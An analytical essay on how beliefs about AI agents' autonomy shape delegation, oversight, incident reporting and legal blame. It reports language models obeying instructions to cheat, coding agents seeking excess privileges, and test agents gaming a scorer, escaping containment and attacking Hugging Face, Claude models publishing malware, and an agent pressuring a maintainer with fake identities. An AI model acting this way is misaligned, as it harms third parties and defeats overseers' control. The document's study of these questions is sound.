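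In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. They could instruct the machine in one of three ways, depending on their group:

- With explicit rules, they stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- With example data, they picked one of three sets of past reports to train it on. One set was honest, one always reported a six, and one cheated some of the time.
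- With a goal dial, they chose one of seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. About half delegated, and their honesty was very similar to that in the first study.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest | Share expected from random choices |
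|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% | Almost none |
| Explicit rules | About 75% | Almost none |
| Example data | About 50% | 33% |
| Goal dial | About 15% | 14% |

The last column suggests caution about the most dramatic figure. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so people who turned the dial at random would have looked almost as dishonest as the real participants. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the size of the reported numbers and when they relabelled the dial. But someone who left the dial near the middle may have been unsure what it did. The drop from 95% to 75% is harder to attribute to confusion, because people who wrote explicit rules had to spell out the lie.

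Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit without telling the machine to lie. People can do this without misjudging the machine's autonomy, since a machine told to maximise profit does work out the false reports for itself. The mistake would be to think that this makes the person less responsible. There is no direct evidence that participants thought so. The researchers asked about moral emotions at the end of each study but could not clearly interpret the answers.

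People don't seem much more willing to cheat through a machine than through another person. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no reliable difference between instructions for machines and instructions for people. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, participants asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%.

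The bigger difference was that the language models obeyed more often. Human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models followed about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. A manager who expects an AI agent to object to a bad order, as an employee might, could therefore be overestimating its independence. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are now old, and current agents may refuse more or less often.

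### Feeling less in control

Simply sharing a task with a machine can make people feel less in control of the task. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), people pressed a key to stop a circle from growing. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle grew too far and turned red, they lost the most. They played some rounds alone and others with an artificial partner called Bobby, a program that could also stop the circle and was set to do so in 30% of rounds.

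In the first experiment, the 123 participants' felt control averaged 68.7 out of 100 when they worked alone and 63.5 with Bobby. The analysis included only rounds in which the participant had stopped the circle, so Bobby had not acted in any of them. In the second experiment, with 102 people, felt control averaged 71.6 alone and 62.0 with Bobby. When Bobby could only watch, it averaged 69.7, which was not reliably different from working alone.

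The researchers also used an indirect measure called temporal binding, which is people's tendency to perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is. Psychologists often treat it as a sign of an unconscious sense of having caused the effect. A tone sounded when the circle stopped, the circle changed colour shortly afterwards, and participants held down a key for as long as they thought the gap had lasted. In the first experiment they reproduced 98% of the true gap when alone and 91% with Bobby. In the second they reproduced 89% alone and 84% with Bobby. People felt less in control with Bobby, but if temporal binding measures what it is supposed to, they unconsciously linked the result more closely to their own action.

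This part of the result is weaker because the differences were small and psychologists disagree about whether temporal binding reflects a sense of agency or just the perception that one event caused another. In the second experiment, the estimates also did not differ reliably between rounds when Bobby could act and rounds when he could only watch.

Dolan (2026) wrote in the PsyPost article *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* that participants felt less responsible for the outcome. But the researchers asked about control, and someone can feel less in control of a result and still accept responsibility for it. Participants also stopped the circle less often with Bobby (68% of rounds in the first experiment, compared with 82% alone). Bobby sometimes stopped it first, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that participants were leaving the work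 to him.

The effect also occurs without AI. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis from the same university, found that people felt less control with any partner, whether a person, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

Even together, these experiments don't show that seeing an agent as independent makes people feel less responsible and so permit more. Köbis and colleagues measured what people permitted but got no clear picture of how they felt about it, and Le and colleagues measured a feeling in participants who had nothing to permit.

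### Giving a "tool" too much access

There is good evidence that people give coding agents very broad access. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can do almost anything a command can. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

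Giving broad access to an agent is riskier than giving it to a script with fixed steps. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested language models in simulations where a tool with limited powers was enough for the job. Many models chose a more powerful tool anyway, or switched to one after a temporary failure. Anthropic describes a similar internal case. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, but an automated check stopped it.

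We lack evidence that people grant this access because they think the agent is only a tool. The PocketOS deletion fits that explanation, but it is one anecdote, and Crane says he did not know what the token could do. Users might also switch off permission checks because they trust the agent's judgement, which is nearly the opposite belief, or because they are tired of being asked.

The little evidence on why people supervise agents as they do points to trust. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, found that scrutiny depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. A direct test would be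 to ask users what they expect an agent to do when it hits an obstacle, then compare their answers with the permissions they have set.

### Which corrections help

Renaming a product is the simplest correction, and Teoh's survey suggests it would change some drivers' expectations. But nobody in the survey drove the same car under two different names, so it can't show whether a new name makes people watch the road.

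Explaining what a system is doing helps somewhat. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz and asked whether its automatic speed control and lane-centring were working. Half first had a short lesson on the dashboard symbols. The lesson helped many people notice when lane-centring was off, but they often still couldn't say why. With or without the lesson, most struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was too far away for the system to detect.

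How a system shares control may matter as much as what people know about it. Some cars switch off automatic steering when the driver tries to steer, while others let the driver and the system steer together. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers used to shared steering were more inclined to take an active role in difficult situations. But the two groups of drivers already drove cars with different systems, so they may have differed in other ways too.

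*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested having users write down in advance what an AI agent may do. In the test, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to Salerno and colleagues, the users' policies blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

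Automated review did much better than people in Anthropic's own test, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but points out that it would still have let 11% through. Automated review also doesn't correct anyone's beliefs about the agent. Making the agent's actions reversible wouldn't either, but it would limit the damage when those beliefs are wrong. When Wu and colleagues asked in a survey what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

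Köbis and colleagues' experiments suggest avoiding controls that let people ask for a result without saying how to get it, since people who had to write explicit rules were much more honest than those who used the dial. Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport the rolls also made them less likely to obey dishonest instructions. The researchers propose making it easy not to delegate, because 74% of participants who had tried both said they would rather do the task themselves in future. They did not test whether this would reduce cheating.

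None of these studies tested the effect of an organisation naming one person as responsible for an agent. Doing so might counteract the loss of felt control that Le and colleagues found. Researchers could test this with a simple version of the same game, telling some participants that stopping the circle was their job, whatever Bobby did. But a named supervisor who has no time to read the agent's commands and no way to undo them would be in much the same position as the human operators Elish describes.

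## What incident reports say about who was in control

Most people who judge an AI incident depend on someone else's account of it, such as a database entry, a company's report or a news story. If the writer describes only what the agent did, readers won't learn who gave it access, what people told it to do or whether anyone had noticed trouble earlier.

### What reporting schemes record

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that editors build largely from news reports, lists the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties for each incident. It has no standard field for an agent's permissions, its instructions or earlier warnings, so readers find these only if the linked articles mention them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have labelled some of the incidents in more detail, including how much a human was supervising the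 system. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* warns that policies aimed only at models could neglect failures of human oversight.

The OECD's monitor uses software to write its entries. One entry, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), states that models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic "autonomously escaped controlled environments". This is wrong about the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, because the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake and Claude had nothing to escape from. The entry has fields for the industry, the type of harm and the system's task, but none for permissions, instructions or warnings.

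The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks described in earlier research, labels the cause of each risk as "human", "AI" or "other". It covers kinds of risk, not particular incidents, and its labels would work badly for incidents because a single incident can have both human and AI causes, as the PocketOS deletion did.

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has found a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The provider must also investigate, but the article does not list permissions, instructions or earlier warnings among the things the investigation must cover. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

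A separate EU reporting duty has applied to the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet it. Signatories agree to report the chain of events and analyse its root causes, including the inputs the model received, any failure of safeguards and any related pattern of near misses. Of the schemes described here, this one comes closest to covering all three missing subjects.

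California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. A report only has to give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, so a company could comply without mentioning what access the model had.

Many incidents don't legally have to be reported. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the law did not require OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have very high thresholds, such as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, says the version legislators first passed would have required disclosure. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging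 Face Incident* notes that companies have no federal duty to report on internal models or incidents.

The US crash-reporting order is narrower but more concrete. It requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver took over at the last moment. The form also records the type of driver or operator and whether the system was being used in conditions it was designed for. An amended version of the order took effect in June 2025. Companies can keep parts of a report from the public by marking them confidential.

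| Scheme | Status | What it records about cause | Permissions, instructions, earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Active, voluntary | Alleged developer and deployer | Only if linked articles cover them |
| OECD monitor | Active, machine-written | Harm, industry and task | No fields |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Research catalogue | "Human", "AI" or "other" | No fields |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk rules postponed | Link between system and harm | Not listed |
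| EU code of practice | Voluntary, supports a duty in force | Chain of events and root causes | Inputs, safeguard failures and near misses |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Short description | Not required |
| US crash-reporting order | In force, amended 2025 | Whether automation was on | Type of operator and driving conditions |

There is very little direct evidence that beliefs about an agent's autonomy change what people report. The OECD entry overstates autonomy and omits human decisions, but it had no field for those decisions anyway. A proper test would give people who write incident reports identical logs, tell only some of them that the agent was "autonomous", and count how many in each group recorded the agent's permissions.

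### "Pilot error" as a starting point

Aviation investigators had a similar problem with human error. During the Second World War, pilots of the American B-17 bomber kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls were nearly identical switches, side by side, which suggested that the pilots weren't simply careless. He proposed giving the switches different shapes so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 accounts of "pilot error" in using aircraft controls and found that about half involved confusing one control with another.

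The pilots had made mistakes, but an investigation that stopped at that finding would have left the switches as they were. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that investigators should treat a finding of human error as a starting point and ask why the action made sense to the person at the time. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is now to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

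Investigators sometimes still emphasize the operator's mistake. In the Tempe crash, for example, the NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause.

After an AI incident, investigators can stop too early in the same way if they conclude that "the model was misaligned". That may be true, just as the pilots really did move the wrong switch, but investigators still need to find out why the agent had access to what it damaged, what behavior its training had rewarded and who could have stopped it. This is harder than in aviation, where investigators work for independent agencies and can read the flight recorders, because the AI company usually controls the logs.

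### Does wording change blame?

Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky (2010), in *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, varied the grammar of accident reports. In one report, a fire breaks out at a Mrs Smith's restaurant table. Some people read that she toppled a candle and ignited the tablecloth, while others read that the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. The first group blamed her more and wanted her to pay about a third more in damages.

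The effect also appeared in a study of the 2004 Super Bowl, where Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast during a performance. Even among people who had seen the video, those who read that he "ripped the costume" wanted him to pay 53% more in fines than those who read that "the costume ripped".

So naming someone as the one who acted can increase how much that person is blamed. But the experiments involved no machines, and they don't show that writing "the agent deleted the database" reduces blame on the company that deployed the agent.

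*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* tested wording about AI more directly. Participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose wrong medical advice cost a user money. The adviser was a human, an AI described in human terms or an AI described in mechanical terms. Participants blamed the human adviser less than the AI advisers, but the way the AI was described made no significant difference to how they assigned responsibility. The study could have missed a small effect, but the result fits Dawtry and Callan's finding that the label "autonomous robot" hardly changed blame for the manager. Epstein and colleagues' description of an AI "artist" did lower the human artist's responsibility, but it also gave the human less to do.

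Wording can mislead readers even if it doesn't change how much blame they assign. In January 2026, several news outlets reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had apologised for generating sexualised images of minors. Grok's account on X had posted an apology, but a user had asked it to write one. Ars Technica pointed out that when another user asked for a defiant non-apology, Grok produced that too.

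An apology normally means someone accepts fault and intends to do better. Grok's text was not evidence of either, and it gave no information about what xAI knew or planned to change. A reader who saw only a headline could easily have thought the responsible party had spoken. Like the PocketOS agent's "confession", the apology took the place of an explanation that only people could give.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

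In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do, but it meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents running an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

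The agents were trying to pass the test, though many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI first described the attack as a search for solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them as well.

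Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. According to KQED, the company had counted more than 17,000 automated actions and wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been expecting. Its records showed that software was carrying out the attack, but not who had started the software or why.

OpenAI's technical report gives dates for what its staff knew and did.

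| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team had seen an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No reported shutdown |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents and their message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, which then crashed | Took it offline, withdrew credentials, blocked known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
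| 7 July | These fixes were in place | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | Evidence linked the agents to the break-in | Blocked the test, told Hugging Face, then told the public |
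| 23–29 July | The research model was mainly responsible | Shut down its model family, stopped its training and found one last running copy |

The tests were restarted on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Keeping the tests off would have prevented that attack.

In fairness, nobody had yet seen a group of agents do this, and the staff did repair the weaknesses they had found. Restarting was reasonable if those weaknesses were the whole problem, but much riskier if the agents would look for new ones, which they did. Staff may therefore have underestimated the agents' autonomy by treating them as a faulty workload rather than as something that would search for another way out. OpenAI hasn't published what the responders believed, so this is only a plausible reading. Its report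 does say that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of security incident.

Poor communication is a better-documented explanation. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of it or of the significance of agents communicating with one another.

The agents were highly autonomous in choosing their methods, and they coordinated without anyone asking them to, but OpenAI had set the goal. When staff decided to end the tests on 19 July, they were able to stop the agents, but they had failed to contain them while the tests ran.

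### Misaligned models or failed safeguards

OpenAI's account starts with the models. It describes four kinds of misaligned behaviour:

- cheating to get a higher score
- persisting with tasks that seemed impossible
- communicating without permission
- adopting goals from other agents

It traces some of this to training. For example, agents in one training run increasingly probed parts of their environment they weren't meant to use, and sometimes earned a reward for it.

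OpenAI doesn't blame only the models. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also says weak escalation of early warnings contributed.

OpenAI describes those warnings a little differently in two documents it published on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". In the blog post, OpenAI therefore admits that staff ought to have acted, not just that a different outcome was possible.

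*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, a 2026 Princeton University report by Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, treats the incident as a conventional failure of operational and technical safeguards. They argue that investigators should begin with what the company's managers decided and how they designed the test, because starting with the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it". They count 64 days from the first warning on 26 May to the shutdown of the last copy of the model on 29 July.

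The 64-day figure is correct for those two dates, but their timeline omits that responders began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 54 days after the first warning. That is still a long time, and the restart happened in the middle of that period.

The Princeton authors also write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". This is true in the sense that people built, trained and ran the models, but it would be equally true if the agents had done exactly what OpenAI wanted. It can't explain why some agents on the message board refused to take part, one of them calling the attack "clearly unethical", while others in similar positions carried on. There is also no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack.

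Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. The events of 19 July support this claim if control means being able to switch the agents off, but the failed repair of 5–6 July is evidence against it if control means keeping them within bounds while they work.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that both accounts are partly right. Its models became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with the instructions and surrounding software OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. Safeguards OpenAI already had would therefore have made a large difference, but the models needed them because of how they behaved without them.

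The human decisions were mostly outside METR and Redwood's scope, so the two organisations could provide little independent check on them. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI answering seven agreed questions, nearly all of them about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI had requested the last question, which was whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

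The agreement left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, how the behaviour arose in training, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were. The first warning, in May, came before the period under review. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was lost, except where the report notes it. It also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the point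 of view of the agent it was reading about.

The narrow scope may reflect METR's own focus rather than an attempt by OpenAI to protect itself. METR studies how models behave, and a month earlier it had proposed a process for investigating incidents. The Decoder reported that the central questions would be what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how they arose from training and deployment. Still, the public has a detailed outside account of what the agents did and reasoned, but has to rely on OpenAI for most of what its staff knew and decided. That could lead readers to overestimate the agents' part in the incident, even if everything in both reports is accurate.

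### Two causes at Anthropic

Anthropic's account of its own incidents changed within weeks. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. Each exercise had a fictional target, and the instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the tests. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

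Anthropic concluded in July that this was "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model. The harness is the software and set-up around a model. Anthropic said Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. The report listed precautions that Anthropic and Irregular could have taken, such as checking for internet access beforehand and reading the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic also said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

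ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by 31 August Anthropic was describing both a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. Anthropic's full assessment in September, which added a fourth incident, names these problems as biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and they kept working on the task even when it could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong to be based only on what Claude had said.

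The researchers changed their minds partly because of an experiment in which they restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. If it had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, clearer signs that they were real should have stopped it. The model did become more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, it went ahead significantly less often.

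Both the misconfiguration and the models' behaviour were necessary for at least some of the incidents to happen. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. But in a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The set-up was the same, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

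A separate incident supports the view that misconfiguration isn't the whole explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, and the model still took actions nobody had authorised. Ahmed's *‘Going rogue’* (2026) reports that an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code.

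If Anthropic had filled in an incident form with a single field for "human" or "AI", both answers would have been true. It would probably have chosen "human" in July, but by September neither answer alone would have been enough to describe who was in control.

### The dispute over "rogue"

On 26 August, when OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports, Fortune (2026) described a "rogue AI incident" in which OpenAI's agents had escaped its control. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opened with the company's failure to act on those warnings. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they give readers very different ideas of who could have prevented the attack.

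Critics object that the word "rogue" suggests an AI has a will of its own. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed quotes, thinks such language makes these systems harder to control. Ahmed adds that it suits AI companies, because humans seem less responsible if the public thinks agents act autonomously. The AI researcher Kate Crawford speaks of "accountability laundering", which is close to what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* objects to the many "rogue AI" headlines about Hugging Face.

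"Rogue" also implies that nobody saw the trouble coming. That doesn't fit well with the alerts at OpenAI in June and July, and it fits Anthropic's July incidents even less, because the models reached the internet through a connection that people had left open.

But critics can underestimate the models' autonomy. Seth said that in Anthropic's case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Anthropic was saying something similar at the time, but its September assessment makes the claim hard to defend. People had told Claude to attack a fictional target, not to publish malware on the real internet. A company that accepted Seth's account might fix its network settings without changing the model's training.

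The best argument for keeping a word like "rogue" is that it makes clear that an agent did something nobody had asked for, and that the cause was more than a security failure. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told Scientific American that similar behaviour has appeared in several developers' models. He said AI companies have a multibillion-dollar incentive to get rid of it and still can't. This suggests that the behaviour is a hazard in its own right and not just the result of one company's carelessness, although several companies could be careless in similar ways.

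There is little sign so far that the word "rogue" has stopped officials from looking at the companies. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues say that much of the public language around the official inquiries into OpenAI "slips into the rogue agent framing". But State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August about "OpenAI's unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and its inability to control its products. TechRadar used the disputed word in a headline, *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, to argue that autonomy gives nobody immunity. These are only examples, and nobody seems to have tested whether "rogue" changes what investigators ask for or what companies disclose.

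"Misaligned" is a more precise word, because it means that a model's behaviour departed from what its developers wanted, without implying that the model rebelled. But it still leaves out what people did. An account of the Hugging Face incident can include both by saying that OpenAI's agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack, after staff had caught them breaking out of their test and then restarted the test.

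## How regulators, courts and juries assign the machine's share of blame

An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and a court can't find it at fault or order it to pay. Observers blame AI systems anyway, but in a lawsuit that blame has to go to a person or a company, or to no one. In Benavides v. Tesla, for example, the jury divided all of the fault between the driver and Tesla, leaving none for Autopilot.

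### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked up flights on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. This was wrong, and the chatbot linked to a page with the correct policy. When Air Canada refused to refund the difference, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

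In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

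"Separate legal entity" was Rivers's reading of an argument the airline never properly explained, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. But it shows that a court may need to know little about a machine's autonomy. Rivers did not have to work out how the chatbot had produced its answer, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

California has since ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had tried this defence before the ban took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a company can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, using much of the same evidence that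 would have supported the banned defence.

### Where mock jurors send the AI's fault

Jurors can still believe an argument that is kept out of court. Nguyen and colleagues tested what people do with an AI's share of the blame after learning that an AI can't be assigned any. They taught 199 people in the US a simplified legal test, under which a party is at fault if it failed to take reasonable care, the harm would not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

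Each participant judged two of four stories about accidental harm. The stories involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript and an AI that deleted a business's data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user who prompted it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

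Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both stories they read, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. They did so in nearly 40% of answers about the manuscript and the deleted data, but much less often in the other two stories.

Some participants mentioned the AI's independence. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and excused its deployer from separate blame because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35%, and pointed out that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings let it.

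Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or user instead of to the deployer. They measure it in two ways:

- *Absolute leakage* assumes that the deployer should take on all of the AI's fault. It is the total increase in the victim's and user's shares, which equals the AI's original share minus the increase in the deployer's share.
- *Proportional leakage* assumes that everyone's share should grow in proportion. If the AI had *a* percent of the fault, each other party's share is multiplied by 100/(100 − *a*). Leakage is the amount by which the victim's and user's new shares together exceed these benchmarks.

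In their first answers about the leaked manuscript, three participants all assigned 40% of the fault to the deployer, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. Their second answers show how the measures differ.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark if the deployer absorbs the AI's 15% | 10 | 55 | 35 | | |
| Benchmark if all shares grow in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | | |
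| Participant P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | None |
| Participant P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | About 0 |
| Participant P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | About 17 |

P033 moved the AI's 15 points to the victim and user and also took 10 points from the deployer, even though the only new information was that the AI couldn't be at fault.

Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 answers. In 71 of these (73%), fault leaked in the absolute sense, to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of the 95 answers where the researchers could calculate it (27%). (They ignored increases too small to mean much, and left out two answers that had given the AI all of the fault.)

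The 73% figure is alarming only if the deployer ought to take on all of the AI's share of the blame. It includes people like P099, who treat the other parties exactly as before, and people who rightly think the deployer did nothing wrong. About 25 of the 97 answers came from the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, which the researchers wrote so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm. The 27% is better evidence that people shift blame for no good reason, but it could include second thoughts about the case. Every participant had to remove the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much answers change when people simply answer twice.

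Even proportional rescaling can leave a victim without compensation, because many US states deny it to victims who are at least half at fault or, in some states, more than half. Suppose a juror gives a victim 45% of the fault, the deployer 30%, the user 10% and the AI 15%. Removing the AI and rescaling the other shares raises the victim's share to 52.9%, so the victim gets nothing in those states, even though no blame has leaked by the proportional measure.

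Seeing a mind in AI does not seem to explain much of this. People who thought the AI systems they used every day were better at planning and self-control assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the stories (a correlation of 0.12), and the link with seeing feelings in AI was just as weak (0.11). Either result could be due to chance, and the margins of error rule out a correlation above 0.3. Joo found a clearer link, but asked about the AI in the story rather than the AI people use. Someone may see no mind in the chatbot they use at work and still think that an agent deleted a company's files on its own initiative. Nguyen and colleagues neither measured nor varied how autonomous each AI seemed, so their study can't show whether overestimating autonomy increases leakage.

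Their participants also differed from a real jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they judged short written stories without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors. The biggest difference is that a real jury cannot assign the AI a percentage. Real jurors may privately assign some blame to the machine and then redistribute it among the parties on the form, or they may think only about those parties.

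### The FTC and the "tool"

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), criticised companies for describing agents in human terms. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan), Ferguson thinks companies use this language to try to avoid liability. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) summarises his message as a call to hold human operators accountable.

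Ferguson's analogy fits a company that tells an agent to do something harmful, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. His conclusion is easier to defend because the FTC doesn't need the analogy. It polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can ask whether a company exposed people to a serious risk or misdescribed its safeguards, regardless of the agent's instructions.

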